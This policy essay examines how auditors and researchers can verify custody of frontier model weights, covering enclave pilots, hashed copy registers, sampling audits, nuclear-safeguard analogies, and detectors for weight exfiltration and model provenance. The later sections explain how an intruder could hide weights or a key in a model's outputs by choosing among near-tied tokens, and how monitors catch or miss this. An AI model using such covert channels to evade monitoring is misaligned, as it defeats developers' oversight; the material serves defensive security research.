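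An enclave holding a developer's weights contains a new copy of them, even if the copy exists for only an hour. The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers. A developer that wants to be able to destroy the copy should therefore start the enclave itself.

Both parties must trust the chip's manufacturer, because it vouches for the keys and nobody outside the company can inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. They must also trust that the rest of the software has no serious flaws and that the approved results don't reveal too much. An enclave would export a layer's weights if both parties had approved code that did so.

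The TEE.fail attack worked on servers protected by enclaves, so Trask and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that a cloud company could read the data only by colluding with the manufacturer and that physically inspecting the memory wouldn't help. An enclave therefore protects weights much better in a building the developer trusts than in one it doesn't.

### The enclave pilots

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried out an enclave with UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving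 these steps.

At that rate, ten separate experiments would take about four and a half hours of joint meetings. That is acceptable for a fixed test before a release but far too slow for interpretability, where researchers use each result to choose the next experiment. Approving a class of experiments at once would help.

The 2026 pilot used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one test, the auditing organisation AVERI ran questions that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other dangerous subjects. In another, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions.

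Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. The model used some proprietary code that the evaluators couldn't fully inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders couldn't build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to check its hashes. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running.

Google trained the model and owned the cloud where the enclave ran, so the weights didn't have to leave its infrastructure. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how safe they would be elsewhere. The evaluators still had to trust Google not to tamper with its machines.

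In both pilots, testers only sent questions to a model and collected its answers. The pilots showed that testers can keep their questions from the developer, which an ordinary API can't guarantee, but didn't test research on activations or gradients. They were also small. The 2026 pilot used one processor with 80 GB of memory, and a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model would need at least seven. Trask and colleagues consider linking many protected processors the next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the processors could leak information about the model.

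### Researchers' complaints and developers' reasons

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that, in January 2026, outside evaluators still often had only query access, little information, and days rather than weeks to work. They argue that these limits make evaluators more likely to miss dangerous capabilities, and sometimes to overstate them.

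Evaluators have few legal means of getting more access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act set no minimum conditions for outside access and that British and American proposals were not binding. The EU Code has since called for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to three levels: queries with minimal information, partial access to internals with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information. If they are right, a developer could sometimes satisfy the Code with queries alone. Developers can also withdraw voluntary access, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes.

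Developers have real security concerns. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, for a Google-supported project. They rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft and querying the model as a medium risk, because queries allow distillation. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, since an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Stolen passwords and accounts left open make every kind of access riskier.

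Hurel and colleagues put activations and weights in a single category for reading internals, which is too broad for deciding what to allow. Someone who takes away 0.3 GB of activations has very little of the model, unlike someone who copies the weights. A developer that treated the two alike would refuse safe experiments. Hurel and colleagues do describe their ratings as indicative, and they recommend enclaves, environments that block exports, and accounts that expire automatically.

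Information about a model can be as sensitive as its internals. Hurel and colleagues rate sharing training data as high risk because the data could help a competitor build a similar model. Researchers could often manage with less information, such as which training methods the developer used. Knowing the methods would have prevented the mistaken explanation involving human feedback, without exposing any weights.

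Developers also have commercial reasons to refuse access. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that long evaluations can delay a release.

Security is a strong reason not to give researchers the weights, as the LLaMA leak showed. It is a much weaker reason to refuse them output probabilities, supervised fine-tuning or small exports of activations, because the developer can limit each of these and revoke access at any time. A developer that refuses these too should explain what risk would remain with such limits in place.

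### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can download an open-weight model and study it freely without risk of leaking secrets. In 2023, several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that open models were too weak for some of their work. One wanted to study how models track what a variable stands for, an ability the best open models barely had. That objection is much weaker now that researchers can download models with a trillion parameters, such as Ling-1T. Running one still takes a server with at least 500 GB of processor memory, which many university groups can't afford without shared facilities.

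Open models are often the better choice for developing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in open models from Meta and Alibaba, even though several of them were Anthropic employees. They could then publish all the altered models, which they could not have done with Claude, so anyone can repeat the audits or try a new tool on them.

But experiments on one model can't establish facts about another. The same tools for reading activations helped with models trained on documents and barely helped with models trained on conversations, although all the models started from Llama. A closed model may differ far more, and outsiders usually don't know how its developer trained it. If a researcher built a lie detector on Ling-1T, someone would still have to adapt it to Claude and test it before relying on it. Anthropic could run that test on its own machines and return only the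 scores.

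## Checking the copies a developer declares

The testers and researchers described so far study how a model behaves, and few of them need to know where the developer keeps the weights. To check an access claim, an auditor has to examine the stored copies. Suppose a developer gives an auditor a list of 400 copies and says they are all under its full set of controls. Some of the 400 may lack those controls, which would make the list inaccurate. The developer may also have a 401st copy, which would make the list incomplete. The auditor can test accuracy by checking each listed copy, but the list doesn't help the auditor find a copy that was left off.

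### What a copy register should record

The EU Code only requires a registry to list devices and locations, which isn't enough for an auditor. A usable registry would have one row for each stored copy, with eight fields. The table shows an invented row for a helpful-only version.

| Field | Example | How an auditor could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Helpful-only version 3 | Run it on a few dozen test questions |
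| Parent | Pretraining checkpoint 11 | Find the parent's own row and the training log |
| Fingerprint | A number written as 64 characters | Recompute it from the file |
| Location | Storage system B, testing cluster | See the file there |
| Custodian | Safety-testing lead | Ask who can reach the copy, then compare the answer with the system's settings |
| Controls | Encryption, two-party approval, no exceptions | Try to open the file without approval, and read the access log |
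| Purpose | Biology tests before release | Compare it with the testing schedule |
| Deletion date | 30 June | Return after that date and look for the file and its backups |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, like those that identify the software in a secure enclave. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 2 TB file takes about 33 minutes, and the auditor doesn't have to take the file away. The auditor should supply or inspect the program that computes the hash, because a rigged machine could return the hash listed in the register without reading the file.

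An encrypted copy needs two fingerprints, one for the encrypted file and one for the weights inside. The auditor can then check the file without asking anyone to decrypt it. For a checkpoint split into a thousand shards, the developer can fingerprint each shard and then fingerprint the list of those fingerprints.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one listed in the row, but the row's description of it could still be wrong. A developer could list its best model as an early checkpoint and give it weaker controls. Running the model on test questions would expose the false description.

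The parent field records which weights a copy was made from, which can't be determined from a fingerprint. A 4-bit copy has a completely different fingerprint from the original weights, so only the parent field connects them. An adapter's parent is its base model, and a merge has two parents. A distilled model may have no parent in this sense, so the developer should enter its teacher model and label it as a teacher. If a test shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can use the parent field to find every related copy that needs stronger controls.

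Some copies are too short-lived to list in separate rows. For example, a training run may save a checkpoint every half hour and delete it two days later. One row could cover all of these checkpoints if it gave the deletion rule and the number kept at any time. The same approach would work for copies running in processor memory.

Staff forget to fill in forms, so the software that saves or moves weights should add the rows to the register automatically. In its current policy, Anthropic plans to gather logs of all critical AI-development activities in one place and use AI to search them for security threats. Logs like these could supply most of a register, but a person still has to confirm that each copy is needed. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* should already check at least every six months which people and programs may access weights through an interface, and custodians could review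 their rows at the same time.

### Committing to the register with one hash

A developer will not want to show outsiders the whole register. But an auditor who sees only selected rows has to know that the developer didn't correct them after learning which ones the auditor had picked. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, solves this problem:

1. The developer attaches a long random number to each row and hashes the two together.
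2. It hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, is left.
3. It publishes the root, the date and the number of rows.
4. The auditor picks rows at random.
5. For each of these rows, the developer hands over the text, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root.
6. The auditor recalculates the root. If it matches the published one, the row was in the register on that date, word for word.

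With four rows, A to D, opening row C requires the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. With 400 rows the tree has nine levels, because 2⁹ is 512, so the developer hands over at most nine hashes of 32 bytes each. The random numbers prevent these hashes from revealing anything about the contents of the other rows. Without the random numbers, somebody could hash likely rows, such as "helpful-only version 3, storage system B", until one matched.

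The auditor should pick the rows only after the developer has published the root. The two sides could agree to base the selection on a public lottery draw held the next day, which neither can predict or influence.

The register changes constantly, so the developer would have to publish a new root regularly, perhaps every month. Rows for deleted copies should stay in the register, marked as deleted. Otherwise the developer could remove an embarrassing row, and an auditor who saw only a later register wouldn't notice.

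A commitment fixes what the developer declared but doesn't show that it's true. A row that lists encryption for an unencrypted file will pass the hash check, and only inspecting the file will reveal the error. The commitment makes a false row harder to explain away, because the developer can't claim afterwards that the register was different.

### What a random check of 60 copies shows

Suppose 10 of the 400 declared copies break the rules and an auditor checks 60 copies at random. The sample leaves out 340 copies. The chance that it misses the first rule-breaking copy is therefore 340/400. If it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 339/399, and so on for all ten:

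*P*(all missed) = (340/400) × (339/399) × … × (331/391) ≈ 0.19

So the check finds at least one with a probability of about 81%. The table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Copies that break the rules | 30 checked | 60 checked | 120 checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 56% | 83% |
| 10 | 55% | 81% | 97% |
| 20 | 80% | 96% | 99.9% |

Random checks are good at detecting widespread neglect but can easily miss a single exception. If only one of the 400 copies broke the rules, the auditor would have to check 380 to have a 95% chance of finding it. This matters because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Even if about 18 copies broke the rules, a sample of 60 would still give a clean result about 5% of the time.

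An auditor can improve the chance of finding a rule-breaking copy by concentrating on the copies most likely to have problems. Suppose 100 of the 400 are in researchers' directories or on partners' systems, and the auditor checks 50 of those and 10 of the other 300. The chance of finding at least one of the ten rule-breaking copies rises to 99.9% if all ten are in the riskier group, but falls to about 29% if they are all in the other group. So the auditor should still check some of the copies that are assumed to be safe.

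Spreading the checks over the year also helps. Five random checks a month, or 60 a year, have about a 78% chance of finding at least one of ten copies that break the rules all year. This is slightly lower than the 81% for 60 checks made in a single visit, because the auditor may draw the same copy in more than one month. But monthly checks can also catch problems that begin after January, and the developer can't prepare for just one annual visit. Whatever the schedule, the auditor should inspect each copy soon after choosing it, before anyone has time to fix it.

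The developer can lower these odds by padding the register with harmless files. If it added 600, the same ten copies would be among 1,000 rows, and checking 60 rows would find at least one of them only about 46% of the time. Publishing the number of rows makes a sudden increase visible. Group rows make the number of copies look smaller than it is, so a row that covers 20 checkpoints should count as 20 copies when the auditor draws the sample.

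The auditor may be unable to inspect some copies. If 40 of the 400 are on classified networks or in a cloud company's own accounts, the auditor can draw conclusions only about the other 360, unless the host agrees to an inspection. The auditor should report the 40 separately instead of quietly replacing them with copies that are easier to inspect.

These probabilities apply only to copies on the register. An auditor who samples from the register can't draw an undeclared 401st copy, even by checking all 400 declared ones. Finding it requires a search that doesn't start from the register.

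### Fewer copies, in fewer places

In 2024, RAND listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. One is finding an additional, less secure copy, which RAND groups with misconfigured security as a way to bypass the main defences. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights.

Having fewer copies in fewer places also makes an audit more informative. If the developer deleted 300 copies it no longer needed, a random sample of 60 would have a 60% chance of including a single rule-breaking copy among the remaining 100, compared with 15% before. If all the copies were on eight systems, the auditor could test the approval software and outgoing data limits on all eight, and use the random sample to look for exceptions that affect individual files.

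RAND also points out that most work with weights doesn't require flexible permission to read all of them. A researcher who can get results through a restricted interface has no reason to save a private copy, so there is one fewer copy to register and remember to delete.

A later RAND report notes that weights are easier to centralise than algorithmic insights, which also exist in code, conversations and people's memories. Some weights still have to be in several places, because a backup in the same building as the original would not survive a fire, and cloud companies that serve a model need their own copies. A developer can't do without these copies, but it can ask why a model needs eight research copies when two would do.

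### What outside reviewers can check today

Companies already pay for security certifications. In May 2025, Anthropic listed several, including SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, without saying which systems they cover. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the controls on a system that the company describes, and a Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies a company's system for managing information security, within boundaries that the company sets, and ISO 42001 does something similar for the management of AI. A certificate could therefore cover the commercial API and the office network but leave out a research cluster that stores checkpoints.

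Even a well-scoped audit of this kind usually doesn't sample copies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard called for "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". An auditor might take 25 requests for access to weights and confirm that a second person approved each one. That would be good evidence that the approval system works for people who use it, but it wouldn't show that the system controls access to every copy. Anthropic also said that outside auditors had reviewed its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic's policy no longer contains the standard or its audit requirement.

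Section 3.6 of that policy, version 3.4, provides for outside review of Risk Reports. Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing redacted and can expect answers to some follow-up questions. The policy gives them no right to inspect systems or stored copies.

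The public could still learn more about weights from such a review. A reviewer of the security section would see the caveats that Anthropic redacted in August and could say publicly whether they matter, without disclosing them. The reviewer also has to judge whether the report has enough information to assess the risks, and could object that it lacks a count of copies. METR did neither in its August review, which dealt only with misalignment.

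Anthropic also promises a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review explicitly does not cover "substantive outcomes". It could show whether a Risk Report came out on time, but probably not whether a checkpoint was encrypted.

In Europe, signatories of the Code send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees. The report must describe all the security measures, the attackers they are meant to stop and the reasons for any departure from the Code's list. It also covers the versions of the model that are on sale or in use. That should include a helpful-only version that testers are running, but not a forgotten backup. A company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national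 security law requires redactions.

The report doesn't have to include the registry of copies. The AI Office can request documents, presumably including the registry, but the Code doesn't set up routine inspections of the files the registry lists. It calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company with a strong security team could conclude that it needs no outside reviewer. Expertise is a poor test of whether outside review is needed here, because a skilled team can still have reasons to overlook its employer's exceptions.

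The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest, requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance with the act, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

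The auditor checks the developer against its own safety framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased weights. If the developer commits in the framework to keeping a register of every copy, the auditor must check whether it does. A developer that commits only to "strong access controls" breaks no rule by not keeping a register. The audit doesn't cover models below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which is the same in Illinois and California, unless the developer includes them voluntarily.

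It is unclear whether an Illinois auditor could sample copies. The act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't mention storage systems. An auditor could reasonably argue that checking a rule about stored weights requires examining some of them, and the developer might reply that access logs are enough. The auditor's report must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor examined any copies, unless the developer redacts that part.

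| Review | Who sets the scope | Can the reviewer sample checkpoints, derivatives and partners' copies? | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | The company | Only on systems within the scope, and auditors usually sample controls | The certificate, but rarely the full report |
| Review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, through the contents of its Risk Report | No | The reviewer's comments, unless the review is private |
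| Reports to the EU AI Office | The Code, along with the company's choice of attackers | No routine sampling, though the office can request documents | A summary, where one is needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The act and the developer's framework | Possibly, if the framework covers them | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

The Illinois audit may also be the only way an outsider learns of a theft in that state. Like California's law, the Illinois act requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft has injured someone, but an auditor who examines access logs could find a theft that hasn't.

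A developer could hire an auditor now instead of waiting until 2028, agree that the audit's scope is the whole register, and publish how many copies it declared, how many the auditor checked and how many broke the rules. A thief would learn almost nothing from figures such as 400, 60 and 2, but the public would learn more about stored copies than it does from any of the certificates.

### Would a register help thieves?

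There is good reason to keep a full register secret, because a thief could use it to find where every copy is, who looks after it and which controls it lacks. If one copy in 400 is badly guarded, a thief who tries them in random order needs about 200 attempts on average to reach it, but only one with the register.

Developers give up little of that secrecy in an audit. The published root reveals no locations, and an auditor who checks 60 copies sees only 60 rows of the register. Illinois explicitly allows developers to make auditors work on the premises and to restrict note-taking and copying. A developer could offer the AI Office the root and randomly selected rows instead of sending the whole register to Brussels, where it would become another target for attackers.

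The greater danger is that someone steals the register from the developer. At 1 KB per row, 400 rows take up 0.4 MB, which an intruder sending out 1 MB per second could copy in under half a second. Limits on outgoing data that slow the theft of a 2 TB file therefore don't protect the register. The developer could split the register into two tables, one for locations and one for controls and exceptions, with different people managing each. It should also identify custodians by code instead of name, because RAND's list of attacks includes bribery and extortion.

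A capable intruder could find the copies even if the developer kept no register. Storage systems have their own directories, and someone who has taken over an administrator's account can search them for very large files and compile the list that the developer lacks.

A register is most useful to a thief when it lists a badly guarded copy, but the developer can find that copy first. Each exception should therefore have an expiry date, after which the developer has to fix or delete the copy. A developer that records its weakest copies but leaves them in place unfixed might be safer without a register.

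## Finding copies a developer has not declared

An auditor can prove that a copy exists by finding the file. To prove that there are no others, the auditor would have to search every place that could hold one, or measure something that an extra copy would change. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades.

### How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their nuclear material peacefully. In IAEA training slides, verifying correctness means checking that nobody has diverted declared material, and verifying completeness means checking that there is no undeclared material.

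Inspectors check correctness mainly by balancing the books. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes this as their basic measure, with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, as complements. For each site, they calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure only 511 kg, they have to find out whether measurement error could explain the missing 9 kg.

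A secret plant with its own supply never appears in these books. The US Department of Energy (2021) reports that the IAEA uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991, and that in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should check whether declarations are complete as well as correct. To find undeclared sites, inspectors now also use satellite images, public information and environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits this combination of methods with exposing discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s.

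Completeness is still hard to establish. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had accepted an extra protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the declared material. According to an IAEA article, inspectors can't deal with completeness effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state.

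### Why weights are harder to account for

Copying a 2 TB weight file leaves the original unchanged, so the developer's inventory still matches its records, whereas stealing 9 kg of plutonium leaves a plant 9 kg short. Making the copy requires no rare material or special plant, only a pocket-sized drive.

An extra copy takes up storage space, uses processor time when it runs, and uses network capacity when it is sent elsewhere. For each of these limited resources, an auditor can try to check whether the known uses account for the total used.

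Many undeclared copies of a model are probably just forgotten, and the developer would be glad to find them, whereas a state with a secret weapons programme is trying to hide it. This difference helps the auditor, because a method that a determined cheat could easily defeat may still find a forgotten checkpoint.

### Scanning storage for weight files

A scanner lists the large files on every storage system and checks which of them contain weights. Some common formats make this easy, because the file begins with a list of the tables of numbers inside it. Unlabelled weights are also recognisable, because most weights are close to zero, so in a 16-bit file the bits that record each number's rough size take only a few values. The scanner then computes the hash of each weight file and reports any file whose hash is not in the register.

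Scanning all of a training cluster's storage is feasible. The cluster that trained Solar Open had roughly 2,200 TB of storage and could read up to 700 GB per second. At that speed, a scanner could read all the storage in under an hour if training paused.

The auditor can also check whether the listed files and free space add up to the total storage. If listed files fill 1,500 TB of the 2,200 TB and 650 TB is free, 50 TB is unexplained, enough for 25 copies of the trillion-parameter example at 16 bits. A random-data test, like the one for erased drives, can confirm that the free space is really free.

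The auditor can measure how well the scanner works by planting dummy weight files. If the scanner finds all 60 planted files, its miss rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to files that resemble the planted ones and are stored in similar places.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can encrypt it, split it into thousands of small files or unplug the drive. Encrypted files still take up space, so the auditor can ask the owner of each large one to decrypt it. A scan can't reach an unplugged drive, and it can reach a partner's account only if the partner cooperates. A program that can read every file would be very useful to a thief, so the scanner should run inside each storage system and return only file names, sizes and hashes.

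### Reconciling computing time

A cluster of 10,000 processors has 7.2 million processor-hours in a 30-day month. An auditor can compare that total with the time the developer declares for training, experiments, serving and idle machines.

Reconciliation is a good test for undeclared training runs but not for undeclared copies. Suppose the records are accurate to within 1%, or 72,000 processor-hours. A secret pretraining run as large as Llama 2 70B's, about 1.7 million hours, would be hard to hide because it would use nearly a quarter of the month's capacity. But a server with eight processors that ran a secret copy all month would use only 5,760 hours, and removing a model's refusals can take about 100, so both would fall within that margin. Storing a copy takes no processor time at all.

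An outsider who doesn't trust the developer's records could instead measure how much electricity a data centre uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this would not work if the data centre also ran energy-intensive work unrelated to AI, and recommends keeping the two kinds of work apart.

The developer could also use a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for such sites through inspections, suppliers' documents, satellite and infrared images, and public reports, but says a data centre that is underwater or otherwise well hidden would probably be hard to find this way. These methods are meant to find buildings full of processors, so they would not find a copy on a drive in an ordinary office.

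### Chips that log the weights they run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep a record of the weights in their memory:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly stops work and copies the part of the weights that the chip is holding.
2. It computes a hash of that part and either stores the hash where the owner can't change it or sends a signed copy to a trusted server.
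3. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a random sample of chips.
4. The owner has to produce weights that match each hash, along with records of the training run that made them.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check, assuming that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 60 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within a month of its end. To have the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations, they would have to check roughly 24,000 a year.

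Serving a secret copy would be even harder to catch. If it ran on eight of the 100,000 chips for a month, checking 60 chips would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one that had logged it, and reaching a 90% chance would take more than 26,000 inspections. Sending the hashes to a server would solve this problem, because those eight chips would report about 24 times in the month. But if the secret copy were identical to a declared model, its hashes could match the declared ones, and only the chips' identities would show that the model was running somewhere unexpected.

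Shavit's proposed system logs nothing about weights that stay in storage, and Shavit acknowledges that finished weights may be "copied undetectably" and run on consumer hardware. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, might have to be exempt. The system is still useful for finding a secret training run, which would produce many undeclared checkpoints.

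### Keys that only approved software can get

A developer can avoid the need to find every copy by making unapproved copies useless. It stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the keys on a separate server. The server releases a key only to a machine whose processor proves that the machine is running approved software (attestation), as in an enclave.

If every copy of the weights is encrypted and a key server controls the keys, a forgotten backup is unreadable without a key, and the server's log lists every machine that has been able to run the model. The auditor then has to account for a handful of keys instead of hundreds of files.

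Encrypting the weights can rule out undeclared copies only if no unencrypted copy ever existed outside the protected machines. Training produces weights in ordinary processor memory, so the protection has to begin before the first checkpoint. A developer that encrypts only the finished model can't rule out earlier copies. Approved software could also contain a flaw that lets it write the weights to a file, so few programs should be approved.

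Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can also generally undermine its attestation, as Shavit notes, and the TEE.fail attack on enclaves was cheap to carry out. Tamper-evident packaging would help inspectors look for damage, but they may arrive too late to stop a theft.

### Checking answers for smuggled weights

A server that answers customers' queries has to send text out, so a developer can't block all its outgoing traffic. An intruder who controls the server could hide the weights in that text by choosing between plausible words. For example, "large" could stand for 0 and "big" for 1.

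In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed rerunning a random sample of queries on a trusted machine to check for weight exfiltration. A model normally uses random numbers to pick each token, and a starting number called the seed determines all of them. In one common method, the model adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the trusted machine should therefore pick the same tokens.

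Tiny rounding differences sometimes change which token a server picks. If "large" has a total of 2.31 and "big" has 2.30, an honest server might pick either, but picking "big" would be suspicious if its total were only 1.10. The intruder can therefore hide information safely only at near-ties, which Rinberg and colleagues found at about 2% of tokens.

On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of what they could hide without it, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer with nothing hidden in it would set off an alarm about 99% of the time at the higher rate and about 5% of the time at the lower one.

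Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, dealt with false alarms by adding up weak evidence over many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. If honest answers are suspicious 10% of the time, the multipliers average 1 (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8), so the score doesn't tend to grow. Six suspicious answers in a row would bring it to about 480, which is above the alarm threshold of 200. The researchers set up the monitor so that honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching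 that threshold, provided the traffic resembles the answers they used to estimate *q*.

The monitor detected every simulated attack on four models by an intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged honest traffic. The 2025 method, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues implemented it, missed these attacks and flagged every honest stream. This comparison is somewhat harsh because the 2025 paper deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

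An intruder who knows the seed can send data using only near-ties. On one Qwen model, the intruder could send 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without detection. At that rate, sending a 0.5 TB serving copy would take about 130 trillion tokens. If a developer's compromised servers produced a trillion tokens a day, the theft would take about four months, or about five days if the intruder first compressed the weights to 20 GB. The monitor might well detect a theft that long, because it would have far more than 250 answers to check. A 256-bit decryption key is a greater worry because it would fit in about 8,500 tokens. An intruder could send out the key this way and copy the encrypted weights by another route.

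These checks can catch a copy as it leaves, but they don't find copies that already exist elsewhere. They also rely on the text being the only way out and on nobody having tampered with the trusted machine or the logs. But they can reveal that a server is running an undeclared version. Rinberg and colleagues cite a related study that detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

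### Testing whether one model descends from another

When a scan or a tip turns up an unknown model, the auditor has to find out whether it came from the developer's weights. Measuring the distance between the two weight files is unreliable because shuffling the units inside a layer can make a copy look unrelated.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying the tables of weights that lead into and out of a layer's hidden units:

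*M* = *W*(out) *W*(in)

Shuffling the units reorders the rows of *W*(in) and the columns of *W*(out) in the same way, so *M* does not change. The method then subtracts a pattern that all trained models of this type share and compares what is left. A score near 1 means common ancestry, and a score near 0 means none.

On small language models with about 30 million parameters, quantized copies scored an average of 0.999, fine-tuned copies 0.98 and heavily pruned copies (with many weights set to zero) 0.94. Distilled students scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. The test also correctly sorted ten public models into three that came from Llama 2 and seven that didn't, although Code Llama, one of the three, scored only 0.34 after much further training.

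The auditor needs both sets of weights, and the models must have the same width and number of layers. The score doesn't show which model came first. In a trial on small networks, an attacker could lower the score to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5% loss in performance, but doing so reliably required a 12% loss. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes another test that works on models with different designs, and uses it to identify the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in a smaller model.

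The results are less certain if the auditor can only query a suspected copy. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the next token that two models choose on random prompts, using unrelated models as a baseline. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived.

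*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in an unusual way. A model that makes the same odd mistakes is probably related. Across 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized versions, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs with a 1% false-positive rate. Four older methods detected 7–19%, with the one by Nikolić and colleagues detecting 19%. Much of that gap came from differences in the models' prompt formats. When the researchers gave every model raw text, the strongest older method reached about 82% and theirs reached 90%.

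A 1% false-positive rate is still too high for a broad search. If an auditor tested 1,000 models and five came from the developer's weights, the test would flag about four of those five, along with about ten unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the method against someone trying to evade it.

A developer that recorded the order of its training data can also test whether another model was derived from its own, because a model tends to remember text from late in training better than text from earlier. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports results for more than 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, a link to the original training order as strong as the one observed would arise by chance at most once in 100 million times.

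### Testing for distillation

A student trained from its own starting weights doesn't inherit the original model's weights, so the auditor needs other evidence to link the two. One option is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that the developer adds to its model's text with a secret key. Students trained on that text can pick up the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

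For each of three watermark settings, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on watermarked answers to mathematics problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the student models in the easiest setting and 45% in the hardest, while the previous best method detected 29% and 1.3%. In follow-up tests with the easiest setting and a 1% false-positive rate, detection stayed at 100% after 8-bit quantization. It fell to 59% after one form of 4-bit quantization, which also made the models much worse at mathematics.

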